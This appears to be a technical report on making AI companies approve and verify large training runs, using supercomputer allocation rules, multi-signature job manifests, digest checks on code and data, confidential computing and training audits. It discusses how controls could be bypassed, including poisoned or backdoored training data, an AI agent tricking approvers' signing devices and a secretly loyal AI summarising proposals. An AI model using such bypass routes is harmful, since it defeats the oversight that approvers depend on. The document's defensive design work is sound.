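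OLCF then creates the project, with an ID and a balance in node-hours. Each member applies for an account, which the lead scientist has to approve. The lead scientist doesn't get an account automatically either.

From then on, a single line in the job script, which names the project to charge, connects the committee's decision to the machine. Frontier uses Slurm. The charge is the number of servers multiplied by the time the job ran, whether or not the program kept them busy. OLCF updates the balance daily, after jobs finish, so a job that starts on Tuesday and ends on Wednesday appears in the records on Thursday.

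Rules differ on how closely a project's balance tracks its actual use. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), another DOE center, in California, charges ordinary jobs half the usual node-hours if they use 128 or more GPU servers, according to its *QOSes and Charges*. A project with 100,000 node-hours could therefore use 200,000 on large jobs. The discount encourages the large jobs the machine was built for, but a training approval should count every hour in full, or the largest runs will get twice the compute that the approvers agreed to.

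### When the balance runs out

Centers differ in how they treat a project that has used up its award. Oak Ridge lets the project keep running jobs but lowers their priority. According to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, the scheduler ranks jobs mostly by how long they have waited, and it treats jobs from a project that has exceeded its award as if they had joined the queue 30 days later. Once the project passes 125% of its award, the penalty rises to 365 days and the project can run only three jobs at a time. The limit applies to the number of jobs, not the number of servers they use, so three very large jobs would satisfy it.

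If the example run used up its 737,280 node-hours, it could compute for another seven and a half days before the heavier penalty applied. Neither penalty has much effect on a quiet machine, because a low place in the queue doesn't delay a job when no others are waiting.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) deliberately does not disable projects for exceeding their allocation, as Renaud (2025) tells new users in *OLCF Best Practices & New User Overview*. It gives priority to projects with hours remaining while keeping the system busy.

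NERSC is stricter, though it doesn't stop overspent projects completely. It finalizes the previous day's accounts each morning, and if a project's balance is negative, its members can no longer charge ordinary jobs to it. Those who also belong to another project with time left can charge that one instead. The rest can submit jobs only to the "overrun" class, which is free but has the lowest priority. Other people's work can interrupt an overrun job after two hours. Otherwise the job can last up to 48 hours, and NERSC lists no maximum number of servers for it. A training program that saved its progress often enough could resume after each interruption and keep running on idle machines.

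When a project overspends its award, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) treats its large jobs more leniently than its small ones. Under ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*, during the first 11 months of its project year, an overspent INCITE or ALCC project can keep using the normal queues for jobs that take at least 20% of the machine, until it reaches 125% of its award. Its smaller production jobs drop to low priority. Argonne favors very large jobs because it built these machines to run them. An approval rule for training runs would need to be stricter with large jobs than with small ones.

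#### Centers that do stop jobs

Argonne applies a firmer rule on the clusters it runs for its own laboratory's research. When a project there runs out of compute time, Argonne LCRC prevents everyone on it from starting jobs until staff add more, although jobs already running may finish. On a training cluster, that exception could let a job far exceed its budget, since a month-long job might start with one day of budget left. Slurm's `safe` setting would prevent this.

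The Ohio Supercomputer Center gives its committee a more direct role. The center automatically blocks new jobs when a project's balance falls below zero, then lifts the block once the project's application for more time is under review. If the deficit reaches half of the previous award or half of the new request, whichever is smaller, the center blocks the project again until the allocations committee awards it time.

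The second block is close to what an AI company needs, because only a committee's decision can remove it. The first block would be a poor model, because a researcher could file a proposal and train while the approvers were still reading it. Ohio also exempts several groups from the policy, including classroom projects and commercial clients. These exemptions may do little harm at a university center, but in a company each one would give people a way around the rule.

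Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) limits overuse without cutting projects off completely. NSC explains in *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use* that most of a supercomputer's costs are fixed, so unused time is wasted. It therefore used to let projects exceed their allocations freely. But low-priority projects could start week-long jobs on a quiet Sunday evening and still be occupying the servers when other users returned on Monday. NSC now blocks a project's normal jobs when its recent use reaches about 1.5 times its allocation. Blocked projects can still run tests, a few jobs using special tokens, and short jobs when the machine is nearly empty.

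The argument about waste is persuasive when the only issue is who gets computing time, because nobody loses anything if a chemist exceeds an allocation on servers that would otherwise sit idle. But the harm from a secret training run comes from the finished model, and idle servers make that model easier to train.

#### Taking back unused time

Centers also worry about projects that use too little of their awards. The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets the schedule of reductions for ALCC's current year. A project that has used less than 10% of its award by November 1, 2026, loses a quarter of the unused balance. Argonne has a similar policy for INCITE, but decides case by case after talking to the scientists.

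An AI company should let unused approvals expire. Otherwise a team could save up several old ones and combine them into a run that nobody had considered as a whole. The company also shouldn't return the unused time to a reserve for reassignment. Under NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, some unused time goes back to a reserve that DOE program managers redistribute at their discretion. If a company did the same, whoever managed the reserve would slowly gain control of approved compute.

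### Months of review for a run of weeks

OLCF's *INCITE 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) set a deadline of June 16, 2025, for time in 2026. INCITE announced the awards on November 17, and projects could start in January, more than six months after the deadline. ALCC is a little faster. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* lists an application deadline of January 26, 2026, decisions in late May, and a start in July.

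INCITE's peer review takes about four months because panels have to compare all the year's proposals before the committee can divide a fixed amount of computing time. No AI company would wait that long, and an approval rule wouldn't require it to, because a company can consider whether a run is acceptable as soon as the request arrives. It would have to wait for the next round only if the same process also decided which team got the GPUs, which is a good reason to keep the two decisions separate.

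Oak Ridge has a quicker process that makes a better comparison. OLCF's Resource Utilization Council reviews users' requests for exceptions every week, such as a longer time limit, higher priority or a block of reserved servers. A week is short enough to fit between a team's last trial runs and its launch.

OLCF also cancels a reservation if the team uses less than half of its reserved servers for more than 30 minutes. This addresses the problem, described earlier, of servers sitting idle under Slurm reservations. The team then has to request a new reservation, but it keeps its approved project.

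### Approving a project and approving a job

INCITE's reviewers approve a research project and never see the individual jobs. Frontier limits even its largest jobs to 12 hours, so the example run would reach the scheduler as at least 60 separate jobs. Approving the project once and giving it a compute budget is much more practical than asking a committee to review each job.

As with Maria's budget, Slurm does not check what the approved time is used for. OLCF requires users to agree, when they get access, to stay within the scope of their approved project. Teams also list their software when they apply. Renaud warns that adding new software may require another review, and that AI tools in particular need care. These rules are useful, but they rely largely on users to comply.

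After awarding compute, centers supervise its use mostly through progress reports and annual reviews of multiyear projects. That may be enough for scientists who want to publish their results and apply again next year. Someone training a model in secret has neither motive, and could win approval for a harmless model, use half the node-hours to train a different one, and report that the first had taken longer than expected.

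## Job approvals signed by several people

In the Kubernetes example, a controller looked up TR-208 in the company's approval system and released the job if the right people had agreed. Anyone able to edit that system could therefore approve a run alone. Digital signatures make an approval much harder to fake. Each approver keeps a private key secret and shares a public key. Software combines the private key with a file to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the file since.

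Under m-of-n approval, at least m of n named people must agree before an action goes ahead. A company with five approvers could set m at three, and its scheduler would start a large job only if at least three of them had signed its manifest.

No AI company or computing center appears to have publicly described a scheduler that requires several people to sign a job's approval. The nearest published design may be *Execution Envelopes* (Tallam, 2026), which gives each compute request a standard record of who asked for what and what the system granted, but has no approvers or signatures. Other systems, including those for software updates, have long used m-of-n signing.

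### Signing thresholds in software updates

The Update Framework, begun in 2009, is an open specification for protecting software updates. Each role has a list of keys and a threshold, the number of those keys that must sign. A thief with fewer keys than the threshold can't make a device install a fake update.

The publisher signs a file that lists the size and digest of each update. Before installing an update, a device counts the valid signatures on that file and checks the update against the listed digest. It counts each key only once, so that a single key holder can't meet a threshold of three by signing three times. A scheduler could run nearly the same checks before starting a job, using a signed manifest instead of the signed file.

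Published thresholds are often low. RSTUF's *Signing Keys*, a guide to software for running such an update service, gives an example with five root keys (the keys that control all the others) and a threshold of two. All five keyholders must take part in the setup ceremony, but any two can make later changes. One device-management product defaults to one signature for the root role and two for production updates, according to the manual page *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*. In *Some questions about TUF*, Kim (2020) asked how to choose a threshold and was told that it depends on how much damage the role could do, and that the root role and the role that signs updates should need several keys.

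### From manifest to launch

Suppose Maria wants approval for the example job of 4,096 GPUs for 30 days. The gate, meaning the software that performs the launch-time check, would handle it in four steps:

1. Maria's team fixes the manifest's exact bytes. A signature covers bytes rather than meaning, so the same settings in a different order would need a new signature. An ambiguous file is more dangerous. If it gave the GPU-hour limit twice, the approvers' screens might show the smaller number while the gate applied the larger. The Update Framework avoids this by signing a canonical form, which is a single standard way of writing the data.
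2. The approvers review the proposal and sign the manifest with hardware keys. These small devices keep the private key inside a chip, and many sign only when someone touches them, so an AI agent that took over an approver's laptop could not sign unaided. It could still show one manifest and send another to the device, but it would have to do this to three approvers.
3. The gate verifies the signatures and counts distinct people. Counting keys isn't enough, because one person might hold two. The gate also checks roles, such as a rule that one of the three must work in security, and ignores Maria's own signature if she is an approver.
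4. The gate compares the submitted job with the manifest, records the approval as used and releases the job.

The signed file might look like this, with the digests and signatures shortened:

```json
{
  "signed": {
    "job": "TR-208",
    "requester": "maria",
    "cluster": "h100-east",
    "program_sha256": "9f2c...",
    "data_sha256": "41be...",
    "max_gpu_hours": 3096576,
    "expires": "2027-01-31T00:00:00Z",
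    "single_use_number": "7d1e..."
  },
  "signatures": [
    {"keyid": "a51c...", "sig": "..."},
    {"keyid": "03de...", "sig": "..."},
    {"keyid": "c877...", "sig": "..."}
  ]
}
```

The ceiling is the job's 2,949,120 GPU-hours plus the 5% margin for repeating lost work. Leaving out any of the main fields would create a way around the rule:

| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
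| Job identity | Another team could attach the approval to its own run. |
| Cluster | Maria could use the approval again on a second cluster whose gate had no record of the first use, or on faster chips that do more computation per hour. |
| Program digest | The team could get approval for one program and run another. |
| Data digest | Someone could swap in data that the approvers never considered, including data that plants a secret loyalty. |
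| GPU-hour ceiling | The run could continue long past the size that the approvers agreed to. |
| Expiry | The team could save the approval and use it a year later, after the approvers' reasons for agreeing had lapsed. |
| Single-use number | The team could submit the same file after the run finished and train a second model. |

The digests help only if something confirms that the program and data they identify are the ones the job actually uses.

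One approval has to cover a run's restarts, so the gate should tie the single-use number to that run at its first launch and reject it from jobs in any other run. The gate has to check and record the number in one atomic operation, or two jobs submitted with it in the same second could both be accepted.

An approval's expiry date should apply only to the job's first launch, so that an approved run can still restart if it crashes in its fourth week. The gate also needs a clock that staff can't easily set back, since an earlier date would make expired approvals valid again.

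Tallam has a good rule for the gate's records, which is to leave the original request unchanged and add what the system granted beside it. If Maria asks for 4,096 GPUs and gets 3,840, the log should show both numbers.

### Separate signatures or a shared key

The file above has three separate signatures, each from a different key. With a threshold signature, the approvers instead hold shares of one private key and produce one signature together. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a well-known scheme of this type and is also published as RFC 9591.

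For a 3-of-5 group, FROST's key setup uses a random quadratic polynomial. The private key is the polynomial's value at zero, and each approver receives its value at a different point. Any three points determine a quadratic, so three shares determine the key, while two reveal nothing about it. Signing takes two rounds:

1. Each of the three participants generates secret one-time numbers and sends a coordinator public values computed from them.
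2. The coordinator sends everyone the manifest and the public values. Each participant uses their share and their one-time numbers to compute part of the signature, and the coordinator adds the parts together.

No machine needs to assemble the whole private key during signing. The gate checks the resulting signature against one public key, just as it would if a single person had signed.

A threshold signature can hide who signed. Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* distinguishes private schemes, whose signatures reveal nothing about the signers, from accountable ones, whose signatures identify all of them. A bank that requires three of five executives to authorize a transfer needs an accountable scheme so that it can trace a fraudulent transfer to the executives who signed it. An AI company likewise needs one to identify who approved a training run that should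 never have started.

Adding the signers' names to the manifest would not make FROST accountable. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that the signers could frame other people by naming them instead. Boneh and Komlo offer a compromise in which only the holder of a tracing key can identify the signers. That suits an organization that wants to hide its inner workings from the public, but a company has little reason to hide its approvers from its own gate.

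FROST has other drawbacks for approvals. In the setup that Connolly and colleagues describe, a trusted dealer creates the whole key and hands out the shares. A dishonest dealer could keep a copy and approve runs alone. Approvers can avoid this by generating the key jointly, but that procedure is more complicated. A participant can also stall a signature by dropping out between rounds, whereas approvers who sign separately can do so in any order, days apart.

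Shared keys do have one advantage, which is better protection against gradual theft. Boneh and colleagues consider a thief who steals one approver's secret each week. With separate keys, the thief can forge a 3-of-5 approval after three weeks. Holders of a shared key can replace their shares every day without changing the public key, which makes the stolen shares useless. With separate keys, the company has to replace the public keys too. That is difficult for firms that hold digital assets for customers, but much easier for a company with five approvers and a gate it runs itself.

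Separate signatures are therefore the better choice here. Their usual disadvantage is size, which hardly matters when the gate checks three signatures on a job that occupies 512 servers for a month.

### Which signature algorithm to use

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not identify the affected methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from a US National Security Agency notice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. FROST's recommended version uses these curves, as do two of the three signature types in The Update Framework's reference implementation.

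Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified a larger curve and long keys for RSA, an older method. But both recommend moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. For signatures, that generally means the ML-DSA standard. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

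ML-DSA may not be safe forever either. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a separate result from Anthropic that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA without breaking it in practice. A new approval system should still use ML-DSA, but make it easy to replace. The Update Framework's key lists record the signature scheme for each key, so a company can introduce a new scheme one approver at a time. It should then stop accepting the old scheme, or an attacker will forge the weaker signatures.

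This matters more at an AI company than at most others because insiders there may have access to models that can find such weaknesses. Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to their internal models.

### Keeping and replacing keys

Approvers leave, lose their hardware keys and occasionally have them stolen. The gate therefore needs a list of current approvers and a safe way to change it. If any three approvers could rewrite the list, they could lower the threshold to one, and each could then approve jobs alone.

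The Update Framework gives the power to name trusted signers to a separate root role, whose keys stay offline. A company could assign that role to board members and senior security staff, who could then name the approvers but not approve jobs themselves.

Replacing the root keys requires signatures from both the old group and the new one. If version 1 of the list has a threshold of two and version 2 a threshold of three, version 2 needs at least two signatures from version 1's keys and three from its own. Each version number must be exactly one higher than the last, so a gate that has been offline can work through the versions in order, and nobody can restore an old list that includes a stolen key. This assumes that nobody can overwrite the list on the gate itself.

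If thieves obtain enough root keys to meet the signing threshold, staff can no longer tell from the signatures which list is genuine and have to install a new list by other means. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Trusted Artifact Signer’s implementation of The Update Framework* describes a commercial product that uses the framework to distribute trusted public keys, which is close to what a gate would need.

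#### The internet's root-key ceremony

The domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses, uses a different m-of-n design. The signatures on its records depend on a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. About four times a year, at least three of a site's seven "crypto officers" help unlock a device, which then signs the keys to be used in the coming months. The officers come from several countries and do not work for ICANN.

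The device produces one signature, which doesn't show who attended the ceremony, so ICANN films the ceremonies and publishes the recordings. A company that kept a single approval key in a locked device would need a similar record of who was present.

When the pandemic prevented travel in April 2020, some officers sent ICANN staff the keys to the boxes that held their credentials and watched the ceremony remotely. That was reasonable for a scheduled ceremony in public view. With job approvals, however, lending out a signing key would give the borrower an extra vote, so a company should appoint enough approvers to cover absences.

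### How many signatures to require

A higher threshold stops more bad requests but delays more good ones. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published error rates for approvers of training runs. Suppose that each of five approvers would wrongly sign a bad request 5% of the time, that each is away 20% of the time, and that neither their mistakes nor their absences are related. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that at least three of them wrongly sign is:

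10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

The same method gives the other rows:

| Signatures required | Bad request passes | Too few approvers available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 67% |

The second column applies when everyone is available to sign. Requiring signatures from three of five approvers looks like a good compromise, because a large run can usually wait a day or two for a missing approver.

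A single approver would make a mistake only 5% of the time. A 1-of-5 rule is worse, because a requester whom four people refuse can still ask the fifth. Enlarging the pool also lets more bad requests through. If three signatures were enough from a pool of ten, a bad request would pass about 1.2% of the time, ten times as often as with a pool of five. The company can discourage requesters from asking one approver after another by recording refusals and holding a request after its first refusal until the approvers have discussed it.

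### When approvers are not independent

The 0.12% figure holds only if approvers make mistakes independently. If all five report to the executive who wants the run, they face the same pressure, and the run is approved if any three give in. Requiring all five signatures would not help much if all five feared being fired.

Even partial control does a lot of damage. Under the 3-of-5 rule, suppose that some approvers sign whatever the executive asks while the rest keep their 5% error rate:

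- With one such approver, two of the other four must make a mistake, and a bad request passes 1.4% of the time.
- With two, a single mistake among the other three is enough, and it passes 14% of the time.
- With three, it always passes.

An approver who signs without reading has the same effect as one under the executive's control. With two careless approvers out of five, the rule is weaker than one careful person deciding alone. Approvers may also sign because a respected colleague already has, so they should decide before seeing each other's signatures.

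A misleading AI summary of a long proposal could also fool all five approvers if they rely on the same model. The risk would be worse if that model were secretly loyal to the person making the request.

The best protection is for the gate to require signatures from approvers whose jobs and pay the executive doesn't control, such as independent board members or outside assessors. Suppose two of the five approvers are employees who do whatever the executive asks, and three are outsiders. If the gate requires three signatures, including at least two from outsiders, a bad request passes 0.7% of the time, compared with 14% if any three signatures are enough. The stricter rule causes more delay, because the company would lack the necessary approvers about 12% of the time instead of 5.8%. A founder who can replace the board may control some of these outsiders too, so they should not all owe their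 positions to the same person.

Careless signing is easier to detect than signing under pressure. The company could occasionally send approvers a request with a planted flaw, such as 4,096 GPUs for a model that needs a tenth as many. The request would name a cluster that doesn't exist, so the job could never run. Over time, these tests would replace the invented 5% error rate with a measured one. They would also show whether certain approvers tend to miss the same flaws.

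## Tying an approval to the code and data that run

A job can have a valid approval and still train the wrong model. Suppose three approvers sign the manifest for TR-208, Maria's run on 4,096 GPUs. The approved container downloads its training code from a shared folder when it starts, so anyone who can edit that folder can change what the GPUs compute. The gate still releases the job because the container matches its digest and the signatures are valid.

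To close such gaps, the company has to pin everything that determines what the job does: the container image, any code it fetches, its settings, the weights it starts from and the training data. These are all files, so the company can identify them by their digests. It can't compute a digest in advance for commands that an engineer types into a running job, so it has to restrict engineers' access to running jobs instead.

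### The container image

Engineers usually refer to an image by a name and tag, such as `trainer:v12`. The tag is a label in the registry (the server that stores images), and people with permission to upload there can usually move it to a different image. If approvers sign a manifest for `trainer:v12` on Monday and someone uploads a new image under that name on Tuesday, Wednesday's job runs the new image under Monday's signatures. Some registries can lock tags, but the approval then depends on whoever administers the registry.

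A reference such as `trainer@sha256:9f2c...` contains the image's digest, so it can refer to only one image. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) recommends attaching signed claims to digests for this reason. Kubernetes accepts image references with or without a digest, so an admission policy could refuse any large job whose image reference lacks one.

The gate checks the job in the control plane, but each server fetches the image later. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a Kubernetes design from the company Confidential.ai that adds a check on the server itself. A plugin intercepts every container launch and refuses any image whose digest is missing from a signed list, even if the control plane ordered the launch. An administrator who altered the stored job would therefore still need an image on the list. Ordinary experiments use new images many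 times a day, so a company might apply the list only to servers reserved for approved runs.

### From the image back to reviewed source

Approvers can't read an image, so they need a reliable link between its digest and reviewed source code. Google's check on Borg uses provenance for this, and two open standards let other companies do the same. In-toto defines a format for signed statements about software. Each statement has a subject, which is a file identified by its digest, and a claim about that file. SLSA, which grew out of Google's practice, defines the claims that make up provenance, such as the source version and the system that built the file.

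With both standards in place, the gate can check an image in three steps:

1. It verifies that the company's build system signed the statement.
2. It confirms that the statement's subject has the same digest as the image in the manifest.
3. It looks up the source version in the code repository and confirms that the required people reviewed it.

The third step is necessary because build provenance identifies the source but doesn't show that anyone reviewed it. The design also makes the build system a target, because anyone who controlled its signing key could link an unreviewed image to reviewed code. Asad and McClurg's company is developing a build system, Kettle, that runs inside protected hardware and has the hardware sign the link between source and image.

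Tan and colleagues argue that SLSA largely omits AI-specific details, such as where the data came from and how a model changed over time. They propose adding signed claims about datasets, sampling rules, library versions, training settings, random seeds and chips. A gate would check these claims before training and then allow, quarantine or block the files. Their position paper has no results yet, so nobody knows how often such a gate would delay legitimate work.

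### Startup code, settings and starting weights

Many research containers hold only software libraries and download the latest training code when they start, which saves rebuilding the image after every edit. For an approved run, the team should put the code in the image or fetch one exact version and check its digest. Blocking outside network connections helps enforce this, because a command that installs the newest version of a package could otherwise bring in code that nobody has reviewed.

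Settings can change the model's size, its data and the length of training while the image stays the same. The manifest therefore needs a digest of the complete configuration, including command-line options and environment variables. The gate should compute this digest after Kubernetes has made its own changes to the job.

A digest of the starting weights stops the team from building on a different model. It also lets the gate look up how much compute went into the starting model, which the company needs if it counts training compute cumulatively. Tan and colleagues would also refuse file formats that can run code when a program loads the weights.

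Restarts need a separate rule, because a checkpoint saved on day 12 did not exist when the approvers signed. The training system should register each checkpoint's digest as it saves the file, and the gate should let the run resume only from a registered checkpoint. Otherwise, someone could swap in another model after a crash.

### One digest for a whole dataset

A dataset can contain a million files, too many to list in a manifest. A hash tree reduces them to one digest. For a dataset of 1,048,576 files, or 2^20, it works like this:

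1. The software computes a 32-byte digest of each file.
2. It joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 digests.
3. It keeps pairing and hashing. After 20 rounds, one digest remains, called the root, and the approvers sign a manifest that contains it.

Changing any file changes the root. To prove that one file belongs to the dataset, the storage system supplies the 20 hashes that were paired with the file's branch, one from each round. The training program hashes the file, combines the result with those 20 hashes in order and compares the outcome with the approved root. The proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, compared with about 34 megabytes for a full list of digests.

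The program should do this each time it reads a file. If it checks the whole dataset on Monday and reads a file on Friday, someone can alter the file in between. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap differently, by hashing every record as it enters protected memory. It turns each record and its position into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same in any order, so the program can still read its data in random order.

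Training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took 5.6% longer with this method on one H100. The hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the task, so the percentage slowdown was much larger for tasks that needed less computation per record. Calculating statistics about a dataset, for example, took over 40% longer.

An important advantage of the hash tree for an approval rule is that the program can reject a file before using it. The product in PAL\*M is complete only after the program has read all the data, by which time the model has trained on any substituted data. However, the tree's root does not show how often the program uses each file, whereas PAL\*M's product changes if a record is repeated. A company that uses a tree should therefore put the sampling rules in the manifest too.

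### Access while the job runs

The Kubernetes command `kubectl exec` opens a command line inside a running container. An engineer can use it to find out why a run has stalled, but also to replace the training script after the job has been approved. Libraries that let staff sideload code or data create the same problem.

For approved runs, the company could disable both and give engineers logs and performance measurements instead. If someone needed direct access to the run, a second person could authorize and watch the session. The run could then restart from a checkpoint saved before the session, so that no changes made during it would carry over.

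Cluster administrators are harder to keep out. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an administrator can use `kubectl exec` to enter even a "confidential" virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts to protect it from the people running the server. The paper proposes withholding the keys to the data until a separate service has checked the software.

### Releasing keys only to approved software

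EnclaveX combines Intel processors with Nvidia H200 GPUs. The data stays encrypted until the following steps are complete:

1. The user writes a policy listing the acceptable software and sends it to a key service. This service runs in protected hardware too, so the user can check it first.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures its firmware, meaning that it computes a digest of it. The firmware then measures the operating system, which includes a module for measuring other programs.
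3. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report, and software compares the report with Nvidia's reference values.
4. The key service checks the reports from the virtual machine and the GPU, then gives the module a signing key.
5. The module computes a digest of the AI program, signs it and sends it to the key service.
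6. If the digest matches the policy, the service releases the keys that decrypt the data or weights to that program.

A company could use the signed manifest as the policy. The key service would then verify the approvers' signatures and unlock the approved dataset only for the approved program. The company would still need the gate, because someone training from scratch on their own data needs no keys.

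#### What it costs

Attestation takes about 1.2 seconds, but running in confidential mode causes a much longer delay. In Schambach and colleagues' tests, it cut the speed at which a language model generated text on one H200 by 35% to 63%, with the smallest loss when the model handled many requests at once. Much of this loss may be avoidable. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured losses of 1% to 3% on newer B200 GPUs with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures.

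Because the EnclaveX prototype ran on pre-production hardware, Schambach and colleagues skipped the step that explicitly verifies the processor's signed report, so the prototype does not demonstrate the whole chain.

They also tested only text generation. Asad and Grunseid did train models, using eight B200s in one server. Each training step took 10% to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit ones, all because of encrypting the traffic between GPUs. A 13% slowdown would extend TR-208 from 30 days to about 34, exceeding its 5% margin.

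#### Training across many servers

TR-208 needs 512 servers, but neither team measured training across more than one. The slowdown would probably be worse across many servers, because Nvidia's confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network. The data has to pass through the server's main processor on an encrypted channel, which Asad and Grunseid measured at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training cluster of 504 B200s whose network can carry 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU. A new standard for connecting devices securely could let the data bypass the processor, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not support it.

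Another weakness of TR-208's H100s is that they encrypt neither their own memory nor the links between GPUs, while Nvidia's next generation encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

For now, a run of this size would have to rely mostly on digest checks by the gate and the servers. The company could add measured boot, in which a security chip records the software a server loads at startup. This would expose an altered operating system without slowing the GPUs, but it would not stop an administrator from changing a program later.

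#### Physical access

In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected machines using a device inserted between the memory and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is currently unrealistic. C8s relies on whoever runs the building not to attempt such attacks. That may be acceptable to a customer renting servers from a cloud provider, but at an AI company that owns its data center, an executive could order a technician to install the device. The company would therefore need rules against anyone working on these servers alone.

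### Checking afterwards which data trained a model

An auditor can also test a team's account of its data after the run. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed using hashes to stop people from training on one dataset and later claiming to have used another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named the general problem "proof of training data". In their approach, the team hands over its data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the auditor tests whether they fit together:

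- The auditor repeats a few stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the team's checkpoints, allowing for small differences between machines.
- A model does unusually well on data it has just seen, and this advantage fades. The auditor checks that each checkpoint shows the effect for the data that the team says came immediately before it.
- The team has to derive the model's random starting weights and the data order from a digest of the dataset. Changing one bit of data produces a completely different order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

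In experiments on GPT-2, these methods detected invented checkpoints, two runs spliced together, and data that the team falsely claimed to have used. Excluding any retraining, the checks used about 1.3% of the original compute. However, they miss small additions of undeclared data, which could be enough to plant a backdoor.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record evidence during the run instead. Their software signs fingerprints of the weights and data at every update and replays a random 1% of updates to confirm the results. It slowed training by at most 19% in tests on two GPUs, with models of up to 2 billion parameters. It can also show that a run did not use a particular piece of data.

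Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared data in the amounts needed for poisoning, but they spread that data evenly through the run. An insider who packed it into a few updates might well escape detection. If replay were the only safeguard, checking 1% of updates would miss every bad one 0.7% of the time if there were 500 of them, and 37% of the time if there were 100. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify a disguised checking program on the trainer's own machines, which is a strong assumption about someone with access to an AI company's best models.

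Zero-knowledge proofs could show that training followed certain rules without revealing the data or weights. They still take a lot of computation, and Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a figure of about 15 minutes to verify one training step of an older image model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small add-on, while the large model stays fixed, as the natural place to start. The proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers only a claimed score for a particular set of weights, so it would not show an auditor what data produced those weights. A company checking its own staff can usually give an auditor access to the data, so it has little need for this secrecy.

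### What approvers still have to judge

A matching digest proves that a file is the one the approvers signed for, but not that they understood it. If someone hid 250 poisoned documents in separate files of the example dataset before the approvers signed, those files would make up about 0.02% of the total, and the root would still match. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

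Approvers therefore need more than a list of digests. They could review what has changed since the last approved run and have people outside Maria's team scan the new data. The approvers should use their own tools to compute the digests from the files they reviewed, because if Maria's team supplied the digests, it could show them one dataset and get them to sign the digest of another.

### Approving changes during a run

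Researchers often fix bugs, adjust settings when training becomes unstable, or alter the mix of data partway through a long run. If every such change cancelled the approval, teams would ask for approvals broad enough to allow almost anything.

The approvers can agree to predictable changes in advance. TR-208's manifest might permit any learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) within a stated range, or a choice of three datasets, each with its own root. Other changes would need a signed amendment. Suppose the team finds a bug on day 12:

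```json
{
  "amends_sha256": "b07d...",
  "job": "TR-208",
  "from_checkpoint_sha256": "5c1a...",
  "program_sha256": "e4f8...",
  "data_sha256": "41be...",
  "max_gpu_hours": 3096576
}
```

The first field identifies the manifest being amended, so nobody can apply the amendment to an older version. The checkpoint marks where the new program takes over. The GPU-hour ceiling stays at the original total and includes the 1,179,648 hours already used, so fixing a bug does not reset the count.

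If the bug is tolerable, the old program can keep running while the approvers decide, so the GPUs don't sit idle. The run then stops at a checkpoint and restarts under the amendment, and the gate checks it like any other launch.

A small bug fix might need only one reviewer from outside the team, while new data or a higher ceiling would need the same signatures as the original approval. The lighter review is safe only if something other than the training program enforces the limits on data and network access. Otherwise, a "bug fix" could change which data the program reads. Approvers should also see every change since the original approval, because ten small amendments can add up to a different run.

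When the team replaces a file, the software has to recompute only that file's digest and the 20 above it, and it can show approvers which files differ. For whole new datasets, Choi and colleagues suggest deriving a fresh data order from each one as it arrives. Each dataset must be large enough that the team can't try every order and pick a convenient one.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this scheme, because the model generates much of its training data during the run. Approvers can instead fix the starting weights, the questions, the program that generates answers and the system that scores them. The run can record a digest of each new batch for auditors to check later. If the scoring system is another model on separate servers, the gate has to check that job as well.

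## What AI companies say about approving and stopping their own training jobs

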